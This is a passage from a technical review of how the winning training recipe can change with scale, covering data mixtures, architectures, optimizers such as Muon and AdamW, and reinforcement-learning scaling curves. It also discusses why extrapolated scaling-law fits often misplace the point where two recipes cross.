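For 520 million parameters, the method's shortlist was 4, 8 and 12 passes on PubMed and 8, 12 and 16 on Caselaw. The researchers fixed these lists before training the large models. Full tests then showed that the best count was 8 on PubMed and 12 on Caselaw, both of which were on the lists. Reusing the best count from 80 million parameters would have raised the loss by 0.85 on PubMed and 2.49 on Caselaw. Keeping the three best counts from 80 million would also have missed the best count on both datasets, raising the loss by 0.21 and 0.66.

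At 200 million parameters, 12 passes was the best of the seven counts on both datasets, and the lists again included it. The simple two-term model's single prediction for PubMed was eight passes, which was worse by 0.038. In later, finer tests on PubMed, 11 passes was slightly better than 12, by 0.006.

With all the small runs included, the method would use 65.6% less compute than testing all seven counts at 520 million parameters. The researchers tested all seven to check the lists, so only a team that skipped this check would get that saving.

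The method is clearly better than reusing a small model's winner, but the results don't show that it is better than testing a few well-spaced guesses without the small runs. A fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes contained both datasets' winners at 520 million parameters, and each dataset's own list also contained the other dataset's winner. Testing only the fixed list would have taken about 5% more compute than the full method by the 6ND formula, but 10% less measured processor time. All the tests used one kind of model, one dataset size and one share of scarce text.

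### Mixtures of sources

Developers must also decide how much of the training text should come from each source, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and web pages. In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the best mixture depends on the training budget. They optimized the mixture of seven sources for a 774-million-parameter model at two budgets, then tested each mixture at both budgets. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

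| Mixture | Perplexity at 0.3 billion tokens | Perplexity at 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Optimized at 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Optimized at 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

The ranking of the two optimized mixtures reverses between the smaller and larger budgets, but each wins by only about 0.004 in loss, which could easily be noise. Even if the crossover is real, a team that used the mixture optimized at the smaller budget would keep about 90% of the improvement over equal shares.

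Kang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the best mixture to shift. Suppose source i contributes β/N^γ to the loss, where N is the number of tokens from that source, and β and γ are constants that differ between sources. In the best mixture, one more token from any source lowers the loss by the same amount. The benefit of each extra token falls quickly for a source with a large γ, so that source's share shrinks as the budget grows.

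For example, suppose γ is 0.5 for Wikipedia and 0.2 for web text, and the best small mixture has 1 billion tokens of each. The best amount of Wikipedia then grows as the amount of web text to the power 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. When web text reaches 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia reaches only 40 billion, and its share has dropped from 50% to 28%. The share drops even though no data is repeated. Real Wikipedia has far fewer than 40 billion tokens, so scarcity would reduce its share further.

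In the optimized mixtures, Wikipedia and scientific papers had large shares at small budgets, and the broad web collections Common Crawl and C4 gained share at larger ones. AutoScale uses the best mixtures at two small budgets to predict the best one at a larger budget. On 10 billion tokens, its mixture reached a given perplexity at least 28% faster than the alternatives. This supports adjusting the mixture to the budget, but it doesn't show that the predicted mixture was the best possible, and 10 billion tokens is a small run by current standards.

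In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assume the opposite, that the ranking of mixtures stays the same across model sizes and training lengths. They call this rank invariance. They trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts loss from the mixture. They then trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters each on new mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a rank correlation of 97%, and the mixture that the formula ranked first was the best of the 64. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the compute for one large model.

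These results conflict with AutoScale less than RegMix's assumptions do. RegMix drew its mixtures at random, and a source's share could be anywhere from zero to very large, so many of the mixtures differed greatly in quality. Even with a rank correlation of 97%, mixtures with similar scores can swap ranks, much as related datasets did in DataDecide. AutoScale compares two mixtures that are both close to the best, so a small shift is enough to reverse their order. RegMix also limits the share of small sources, because a large run would not have enough of their text. This limit excludes many of the mixtures in which repetition would cause a crossover.

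Kang and colleagues tested RegMix and found that the mixture it chose at 0.3 billion tokens had a loss 0.031 lower than equal shares at that budget, but only 0.009 lower at 1.2 billion tokens. The mixture still beat equal shares, as rank invariance predicts, but most of its lead disappeared. Small experiments can therefore be good at rejecting poor mixtures but unreliable for choosing between good ones.

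### Fine-tuning data

Developers face similar choices in fine-tuning, when they train a finished language model further on example instructions and answers. In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the best sequence of filtering, mixing and deduplication steps for 90,000 examples. The sequences they found beat single filters on average for three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Checks on transfer from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters also supported combining steps.

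However, the researchers chose how much data each single filter keeps by testing at 1.5 billion parameters, and reused those amounts for the other models. If larger models benefit from looser filters in fine-tuning, as they do in pretraining, reusing the amounts would put the single filters at a disadvantage in larger models.

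## Crossovers between architectures, optimizers and reinforcement-learning methods

Assumptions built into an architecture can partly replace training data, because the model doesn't have to learn them from examples. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters at every position in an image. This builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn how they relate.

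Such assumptions help most when examples are few. With enough examples, a more flexible model can learn the same regularities, along with the exceptions that a rigid design can't express. In the scaling law, a good assumption lowers A, the reducible loss at the start. If the assumption is slightly wrong, it may also lower the exponent or raise the irreducible loss, and either can make the curves cross.

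Dosovitskiy and colleagues saw such a reversal in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on about 300 million. Many researchers concluded that convolutions hold large models back. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), however, Smith and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute. The 2020 reversal held for the networks compared, but it didn't show that every convolutional design would fall behind at scale.

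### Ten architectures

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures on text by training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained every model for the same number of steps with the same optimizer, then fine-tuned it on language tasks. The standard Transformer improved fastest as compute grew, though other designs sometimes did better at a given size.

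One example is the Evolved Transformer, which combines convolutions and attention and was found by an automated search. The table shows its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Size | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Evolved Transformer's extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 | 8% |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 | 14% |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 | −11% |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 | 44% |
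| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 | 12% |

The Evolved Transformer leads the standard Transformer at the small size and trails it at the base size, but its early lead may come only from extra compute. Judging by the standard Transformer's own scores, 14% more compute adds about one point at the small size, which is the Evolved Transformer's entire lead there. The same is true at the tiny size. At equal compute, the two designs start roughly level and then separate, so the table is better evidence of divergence than of a crossover.

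Other designs fell behind the standard Transformer more clearly as models grew. The Performer approximates attention using less compute, and its loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16 between the base and large sizes, while the standard Transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. A design based on lightweight convolutions was almost level with the standard Transformer at the tiny size (2.50 against 2.47) but far behind at XL (1.75 against 1.49).

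The Switch Transformer outperformed the standard model, but lost this lead at its largest size. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and so can hold far more parameters than it uses at once. The second-largest version reached a loss of 1.56 with a third less compute per pass than the standard model needed for 1.61. The largest version used nearly twice as much compute as the second-largest and reached 1.62, no better than a standard model that used a fifth less compute.

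Tay and his co-workers warned readers not to treat this apparent crossover as a real one, because they had scaled up that last model poorly. Later evidence supports the warning. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 scaling law by Krajewski and colleagues in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over standard ones grows with compute. A developer who trusted the 2022 curve would have dropped a design now used in models with a trillion parameters.

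### Growing a model during training

Chen's team also tested whether architectural changes can raise the scaling exponent. Their best design starts training with fewer layers. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through, it copies a block of middle layers and trains the copies separately. The idea is that networks learn simple patterns first, so much of a deep network's computation is wasted early in training.

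The researchers tuned each architecture separately, including its learning rate and number of tokens per parameter. They trained models with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs on FineWeb, a dataset of web text. Over that range, the compute-equivalent gain of growth over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 to 1.55.

They repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of the same collection. The fitted laws for this dataset give a gain of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs, 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 and 2.7 at 10^25. They checked the 1.8 figure by training a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, whose loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They didn't train a standard transformer at that budget, so the baseline for that figure is still extrapolated. The figure for 10^25 FLOPs requires extrapolating both curves by almost another factor of 10,000 in compute.

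Growth was ahead at every budget tested, and its lead widened with compute, so this is not a crossover. The measured gains imply an exponent about 4% larger than the standard transformer's. If the same scaling laws held for smaller runs, the curves would cross near 10^15 FLOPs, far below any budget at which a developer would choose between the two methods.

Poor tuning can hide an advantage like this. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler change that normalizes the signal between blocks and adds back the output of the early layers. With hyperparameters tuned for this design, its gain rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over the same range. The improvement in the exponent disappeared when the design used the standard transformer's hyperparameters.

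In one of the team's experiments, the best design did change with compute. A looped transformer passes each token through the same middle layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. On fresh text, the best number of passes stayed between one and two at every budget. When the team instead trained ten times over on the same 100 million tokens, the best number rose with compute, from about one to about seven. At the largest budget, looping lowered the loss by 0.11.

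The likely reason is that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, not how many layers it runs. Stronger weight decay also limits overfitting, but even with weight decay tuned at every size, single-pass models needed 2.2 times as much compute to match the looped ones. As with the strict data filters, single-pass models would do better in a small test on fresh text but lose once the data repeat.

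### A shrinking lead over AdamW

Optimizer benchmarks have mostly found that one optimizer's lead over another shrinks as models grow. In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, described earlier, the best speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 to 1.1 times. Many earlier papers had claimed speedups of up to 2 times. Weak baselines explain much of the difference. Changing only the learning rate in the widely copied GPT-3 recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

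To avoid this, the team tuned all eleven optimizers one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. The best settings differed a lot. For example, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, a simpler optimizer that uses only the sign of each update, and about 0.1 for AdamW. The fastest optimizers, including Soap and Kron, were all matrix-based, like Muon.

The team also saw the loss curves of two optimizers cross several times within a single run as the learning rate decayed, which is another reason to compare only finished runs.

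Muon's lead over AdamW had shrunk but not disappeared at 1.2 billion parameters. Its loss was still lower, although its average over ten benchmarks was no better (66.98% against 67.15%). The measurements fit three different outcomes for larger models. If the speedup kept falling at the same rate, it would reach 1 at about 3 billion parameters. The team's fitted scaling laws predict that Muon would be slightly behind at 7 billion. If the speedup levelled off at 1.1, Muon would stay ahead.

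### Why the benchmarks disagree

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and got a different ranking. Their best optimizers at the largest size were AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradients. In Wen's benchmark, Muon clearly beat MARS. Wen's team attributes the difference mainly to batch size, because noise reduction matters most in small batches. Much of Semenov's tuning used batches of 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen's batches had at least 400,000.

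Semenov and colleagues also observed reversals directly. At 720 million parameters, Soap beat AdamW in runs of up to about 20 tokens per parameter, but AdamW overtook it in longer ones. Sophia, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the loss, beat AdamW in the shortest runs but fell well behind as runs got longer. With large batches, Lion could beat AdamW at 124 million parameters but not at 720 million.

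The Soap result contradicts Wen's benchmark, where Soap's lead over AdamW grew with longer training. A likely reason is that Semenov's team tuned each optimizer near 20 tokens per parameter and kept those settings for longer runs. When they retuned the 124-million-parameter models for a run eight times longer, Soap moved closer to the leader. In their tests of weight decay, AdamW with a value of 0.5 beat AdamW with 0.1 at every training length except the longest. A crossover between two optimizers may therefore come from settings that suited both in short runs but only one in long runs.

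Qiu and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains the shrinking speedups. In their experiments, Muon kept a 1.4-fold advantage when they scaled both the learning rate and weight decay correctly with model width. Soap kept about the same advantage, as did Shampoo, another matrix-based optimizer.

AdamW and Muon need different weight-decay rules because standard weight decay shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a fixed coefficient. With AdamW, wider networks need a lower learning rate, so the shrinkage falls too. Muon controls the overall size of each update, so the best learning rate for its hidden layers barely depends on width. The shrinkage therefore stays roughly constant and becomes too strong in wide models. Muon then does steadily worse against AdamW as models grow, even though the optimizer itself scales well.

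It isn't clear how much of the decline in Wen's results this explains. Wen's team found one weight-decay setting for Muon that stayed close to the best across their smaller models, so they retuned only its learning rate. At 1.2 billion parameters, they fully checked their predicted settings for AdamW but not for Muon. Qiu's models had the same shapes as Wen's but were trained with a smaller batch and different data. Still, Qiu's result is good evidence that a shrinking lead can come from the rules for setting hyperparameters. The nearly parallel curves in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* are also evidence against a general decline.

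*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) shows how far tuning can change the trend. It compares Muon with constant weight decay to Muon with weight decay that decreases along with the learning rate. The table gives the second version's lead in bits per byte.

| Active parameters | Lead with shared settings | Lead with each version tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.035 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.031 | 0.0040 |
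| 15 million | 0.024 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the lead shrinks as models grow, so a team might expect a crossover. After tuning, the lead is much smaller but grows with model size. At the smallest size, tuning cut the estimated compute saving from 1.52 times to 1.03 times. The growth in the tuned lead is tentative because the models are tiny, the two larger sizes used one seed each, and some of the best settings at those sizes lay outside the range that Xin tested.

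### Muon in larger models

Results from 2026 extend the comparison well beyond 1.2 billion parameters, though not yet for language models. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on image-generation models of four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower validation loss at every size through most of training, and its best image-quality scores were 13% to 19% better. There was no sign of a crossover with model size. However, AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in wall-clock time at all four sizes, because each Muon step takes longer.

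For language models, the evidence for Muon at large scale is that developers now use it. Moonshot AI has trained trillion-parameter models with it, and Xin notes that Microsoft used it for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. These runs show that Muon works at that size, but showing that it beats AdamW there would take an equally large run with AdamW. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to favourable circumstances. Moonshot's models consist mostly of small matrices, which keeps Muon's extra computation manageable, and its software happened to store them in a way that suited Muon.

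One part of Muon could cause a real crossover if developers used it unchanged in larger models. Muon uses a few rounds of matrix multiplication to give every direction in a matrix's update approximately the same strength, but this fails for directions that start out too weak. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured the directions' starting strengths in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most layers, they fell slowly as models grew, roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.25. In some late layers, the exponent was as steep as −0.96.

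If a model grows 10,000-fold, the weak directions shrink about tenfold in the first case and about 7,000-fold in the second. The version of Muon that works in small models would then fail in those late layers. More rounds of multiplication or better-chosen coefficients fix this, and DeepSeek-V4 already uses a more accurate version.

Theory gives some reason to expect that optimizers also have different scaling exponents. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Jain and Ramani measured an exponent of 0.31 for one matrix-based method and 0.12 for plain gradient descent, but only in a simplified regression problem.

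### An S-shaped law for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often track the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that are correct. It usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

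Here R₀ is the pass rate before training and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The points come from successive moments in one long run, so this is a learning curve in the sense used earlier. A developer deciding how long to train still risks picking a method that leads early but is overtaken later.

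When C is far above C_mid, the distance to the ceiling is approximately (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B. This distance falls as a power of compute, so the ceiling corresponds to the irreducible loss and B to the exponent.

Suppose two methods both start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B = 2. The fast method has a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.50. The slow one has a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.60.

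| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.240 |
| 3,000 | 0.470 | 0.400 |
| 4,000 | 0.482 | 0.456 |
| 4,800 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| 10,000 | 0.497 | 0.567 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.600 |

A team that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would pick the fast method and give up 0.10 in a run of 100,000.

Methods with the same ceiling can also cross. If they also have the same C_mid, the one with the larger B performs worse below C_mid and better above it. The difference then shrinks as both approach the ceiling, so choosing the wrong method makes training take longer but hardly affects the final result.

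### Which choices moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test which design choices change the ceiling on performance and which change only how fast training approaches it. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and scored it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They first tested choices one at a time for about 4,000 GPU-hours.

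Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training rule depends on their ratio. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The loss function, which determines how much each answer changes the model, also affected the ceiling. Two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, clearly beat the older DAPO.

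Other choices mainly affected speed. Sending each update to the answer-generating machines as soon as it was ready meant they sat idle less often, so the model approached almost the same ceiling sooner. Different ways of rescaling the rewards made little difference.

The paper's abstract lists the selection of training problems among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in the direct comparison, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling.

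The team then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions reached a similar ceiling, even those that went back to DAPO or lower precision. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a change that raises it in one recipe may not raise it in another. The 32-bit fix made little difference to ScaleRL with the 8-billion-parameter model but helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model.

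Some choices produced crossovers in the measured results. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens made the model improve more slowly at first, but it later overtook the version with the shorter limit. Larger batches also started more slowly and later overtook smaller ones. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising, so a team watching only that pass rate could keep the smaller batch too long.

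### How far the extrapolations held

The researchers tested their fits by continuing the runs. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results at 16,000, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted the longest run's result at 100,000. For the larger mixture-of-experts model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These are strong results, but they extend the curves by a factor of only two or three, and teams choosing a pretraining recipe often have to extrapolate much further.

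Across three repeats of the same recipe, the ceiling varied by about 0.02 either way. An error of that size matters most when two ceilings are close. In the example above, the curves cross at 4,800 GPU-hours. They would cross at about 10,900 if the slow method's ceiling were 0.52, and never if it were 0.50.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, raise a more basic problem. The plateau appears only late in training, and most runs with limited compute end before they reach it. Up to that point, a straight line fits about as well:

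R(C) = R₀ + b log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. The line has no ceiling. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems, and a second copy on maths and coding problems. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps with an average R² above 0.99. The researchers also prove that both formulas are good approximations over a limited range of compute in a simplified model of how training shifts a model between reasoning strategies.

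The choice of formula can greatly change where a crossover is predicted. In the example, a team might measure both methods at 1,000 and 3,000 GPU-hours, where the fast method's lead falls from 0.11 to 0.07. If pass rate is plotted against the logarithm of compute, straight lines through these points meet at about 20,500 GPU-hours, more than four times the compute at which the methods actually cross. The predicted pass rate there is 0.68, which is above either method's ceiling.

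Khatri's longest runs continued until the curves bent, so their estimated ceilings are better supported than any from a short run. Smaller teams don't have that evidence. The fits at step 200 did not distinguish Cheng and colleagues' two runs. When the team continued them to nearly twice the compute, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with maths and coding levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

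## Why extrapolated curves misplace the crossover

A forecast of one recipe's loss can be very accurate and still be too rough for choosing between two recipes. At the team's target of 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, the refitted Chinchilla law gives a loss of 2.13. Most developers would call a forecast that misses by half a percent, or 0.011, a success. But only 0.31 of the loss is reducible, so lowering it by 0.011 would take about 20% more compute. That is more than Muon's advantage over AdamW in the largest models Wen and colleagues trained. If the forecasts for two equally good recipes each miss by half a percent, in opposite directions, one recipe will seem to need 1.5 times as much compute as the other.

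Forecasts of benchmark scores have the same problem, as the eight extrapolation methods tried on DataDecide showed.

### Accurate forecasts for single recipes

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI fitted L(C) to smaller models that used up to 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it was highly accurate.

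More recent forecasts come with exact errors. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026) is the model card for one of a series of openly released models. Marin registered a forecast in advance for the largest model in the series, which has 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 1/300 of the training run's compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOPs and predicts the losses of five later models, which used up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

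Predicting a loss to within a few percent is fairly easy because losses change slowly as compute grows. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys published scaling laws and finds that nearly all have an exponent of about 0.05 when the formula leaves out the irreducible loss. With that exponent, a hundred times as much compute lowers the loss by only 21%. A forecast for the same increase that wrongly used 0.045 would be 2.3% too high.

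None of these forecasts had to rank two recipes. The developers had also worked to make their recipes predictable. OpenAI built its infrastructure and optimization methods to behave consistently across scales. Marin's recipe uses fixed rules to set the model's shape and learning rate for each compute budget, and its optimizer holds the norm of each weight matrix constant, so there is no weight decay to tune. When a team compares a new recipe with its usual one, the new recipe has rarely had this much work, so its forecast is probably less reliable.

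### How errors grow with distance

Suppose a recipe follows a pure power law, L = A/C^α, and the fitted curve is correct at the largest test run but its exponent is too large by δ. At r times that compute, the predicted loss is too low by a factor of r^δ, so the error in its logarithm is δ × ln(r). If δ is 0.001, the predicted loss is too low by 0.2% at 10 times the compute, 0.5% at 100 times and 0.9% at 10,000 times.

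When a team compares two recipes, only the difference between the errors in their fitted exponents matters. If both exponents are too large by the same amount, the predicted order is still right, but if one is too large and the other too small, the errors add up.

Lourie and colleagues give an exact formula for how much one inaccurate measurement changes a forecast. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of compute. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the measured values, and the weight of size j is

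1/K + (u_T − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

Here K is the number of test sizes, u_j is the logarithm of compute at size j, ū is the average of the u_j, and u_T is the logarithm of the target compute. S is the sum of the squared distances of the u_j from ū.

For example, the team might test four evenly spaced sizes from 1.2 × 10^18 to 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs and forecast the loss at 100 times the largest. The weights on the four measurements, from smallest to largest, are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. A 0.5% overestimate of the largest test model's loss therefore makes the forecast 0.8% too high, while the same error on the smallest makes it 0.55% too low. If all four measurements have independent errors of the same typical size, the forecast's typical error is 2.1 times that of a single measurement. For a target 10,000 times beyond the largest test, it is 3.4 times.

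These figures assume that the irreducible loss is known. Usually the team has to estimate it, which makes the errors much larger. In small runs, a low irreducible loss with a small exponent gives almost the same curve as a high irreducible loss with a large exponent. The two curves separate only when they start to flatten. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren) describes the same problem, with uncertainty about the irreducible loss tied to uncertainty about the other two constants.

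In this example, a recipe has an irreducible loss of 1.82, an exponent of 0.178 and a reducible loss of 1.62 at the smallest test. These values are close to those in Besiroglu's fit. A team trains models at 1, 10 and 100 times the starting compute and solves for the three constants. The table shows the effect of an error of 0.01, or about 0.4%, in the loss of the largest test model.

| Error in the largest test | Fitted irreducible loss | Fitted exponent | Predicted loss at 10,000 times |
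|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 too low | 1.73 | 0.166 | 2.10 |
| None | 1.82 | 0.178 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 too high | 1.90 | 0.190 | 2.17 |

Two identical recipes with opposite errors would appear to differ by 0.07 at the target, as much as the team would gain from four times the compute. If the team knew the irreducible loss and fitted only the other two constants, an error of 0.01 in the largest test would move the forecast by 0.008 instead of almost 0.04.

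This is why the irreducible loss varied so much when Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on independent samples of runs. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but spread apart further out. Far enough from the data, comparing two fitted laws amounts to comparing two estimates of the irreducible loss, and these estimates are unreliable unless the data extend to where the curves begin to level off.

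Their laws were accurate over shorter extrapolations. The law fitted to all the small runs predicted the losses of 268-million-parameter models, which used about 60 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. The typical error was 0.0045 bits per character, or roughly 0.014 in loss per token, again about half a percent.

Crossovers are even harder to predict than losses, because the two curves usually meet at a shallow angle. Suppose two recipes have the same irreducible loss and exponents that differ by 0.005. Near the team's target, the gap between their losses changes by only about 0.0036 for every tenfold increase in compute, so an error of that size in the predicted gap moves the predicted crossover by a factor of ten in compute. That error is less than 0.2% of the loss, so a forecast as accurate as Marin's could still be off by that much.

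In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues described two scaling laws for the same models that crossed when extrapolated. One predicted the loss from compute, and the other predicted the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. They recommended increasing data only slowly as compute grew, so at some very large scale the first law predicted a lower loss than the second allowed. The laws had to fail before that point, but they warned that the point's location was "highly sensitive to the precise exponents".

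### Xiao's extrapolation test

Xiao tested whether fitted curves could predict the last of the three crossovers described earlier, in which the baseline overtook the bundle of changes at 2–3 × 10^20 FLOPs. Xiao fitted L(C) to five models per recipe, the largest of which used about 4 × 10^19 FLOPs. The fitted curves crossed at 4–5 × 10^21 FLOPs, 13 to 25 times the compute of the actual crossover. Anyone relying on this forecast would have picked the wrong recipe for any target between about 3 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^21 FLOPs.

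The bundle departed from its predicted curve at around 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The baseline followed its curve until around 10^21 FLOPs, 25 times that model's compute. The baseline was still close to its forecast when the real crossing occurred, so the crossing probably came early because the bundle did worse than predicted.

Both fits captured the general trend, and Xiao objects only that they weren't precise enough for a comparison. The test offers little to explain the failure. With five points to fit three constants, small measurement errors could have moved the crossing a long way. The bundle may also have needed its own learning-rate rule, since the one it used came from a search on the baseline.

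Xiao contrasts this result with GPT-4 and notes that the conditions that made OpenAI's forecast possible are unclear. The two results are compatible, because Xiao had to predict the small difference between two curves, while OpenAI only needed one curve to end close to the right value. The need for greater precision is only part of the explanation, though, since both of Xiao's curves visibly departed from their forecasts within a 30-fold extrapolation, which is much shorter than OpenAI's.

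### Normalization before or after each layer

Lourie and colleagues examined a comparison of post-norm and pre-norm Transformers in which the predicted winner depends on how the fit treats the irreducible loss. Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. The original Transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the signal after adding each layer's output to it. Later designs use pre-norm, which normalizes the input to each layer instead.

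Post-norm models were hard to train, so researchers proposed pre-norm in 2018 to make training more stable. A 2019 study favoured pre-norm in most settings but found post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data. Xiong and colleagues settled the question only in 2020, by showing mathematically that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training. Pre-norm's advantage is largest in deep models, which are expensive to test.

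Lourie and colleagues asked whether they could have found the answer with small models. They trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, choosing the hyperparameters and the numbers of layers and attention heads at random. For pre-norm, they tried 128 configurations at each size. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511 configurations at the smallest size, 512 at the middle size and 128 at the largest. They evaluated each configuration at eight points in training, decaying the learning rate before each evaluation, so that they could measure the effect of data as well as model size. By the 6ND formula, all this took about as much compute as four or five training runs with 1 billion parameters.

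They first fitted two versions of the scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them at 134 million parameters. One version gave each design its own irreducible loss, and the other gave both designs the same one. Both predicted the larger models about equally well, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

They then fitted both versions to all three sizes and extended the curves. Pre-norm was better throughout the tested range. With separate irreducible losses, the curves predicted that post-norm would overtake it at a scale beyond any they had tested, but with a shared irreducible loss, pre-norm's predicted lead grew with compute. The predicted crossover therefore depends on an assumption about irreducible loss, which can't be measured with small models.

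The researchers prefer pre-norm for three reasons. First, it does better at scales close to those measured, where the laws are most reliable. Second, it keeps its lead if both designs approach the same final loss, which is plausible because both learn from the same text. Third, post-norm was harder to tune in every check, so even if it is better in theory, developers may not find good settings for it. Even in the largest models, many post-norm configurations ended up at the same poor loss, while pre-norm configurations increasingly gathered near the best loss.

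The last reason also casts doubt on the predicted crossover. Post-norm's curve fitted less well than pre-norm's, and the researchers think more tuning would improve it. If the best post-norm configurations at 4 million parameters were further from the true optimum than those at 134 million, the fitted curve would be too steep, and post-norm appears to overtake pre-norm at larger scale because its curve is steep.

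Pre-norm is the standard choice today, so their conclusion agrees with what developers found at scale. But the researchers knew the answer beforehand, and they had two sets of predictions to choose from. Their advice to trust the fit near the data would also have failed in Xiao's test, where the recipe that led near the data lost. Sharing the irreducible loss is a reasonable default when two recipes train on the same text, because it removes the largest source of random error, but it also rules out any crossover that comes from a real difference in irreducible loss.

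### Which errors more small runs can fix

An extrapolated comparison can fail because the small runs are too few or too noisy, which adding more of them reliably fixes. It can also fail because the formula is wrong or because training starts to behave differently at a larger scale, and more small runs don't reliably fix either of those problems.

In the example with three test sizes, averaging 16 runs at each size would cut a random error of 0.01 to 0.0025, and the resulting error at the target from almost 0.04 to about 0.009. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), which compares two designs for matching images with text, the fits had smaller errors and narrower confidence intervals as they included more runs. The additional runs were also larger, however, so part of the improvement came from a shorter extrapolation.

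Lourie and colleagues worked out how to divide a tuning budget among four evenly spaced sizes when the target is one step beyond the largest. From smallest to largest, the sizes have weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the forecast, so an error at the second-smallest size has no effect on it. If a run at each size takes four times as much compute as one at the size below, the largest size should get about 20% fewer runs than the next largest but about three times as much total compute. The researchers have not yet tried this plan.

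The plan also assumes that the formula is right. The middle sizes have little effect on the fitted line, but they are needed to check whether a straight line is appropriate, because a line will fit any two points exactly.

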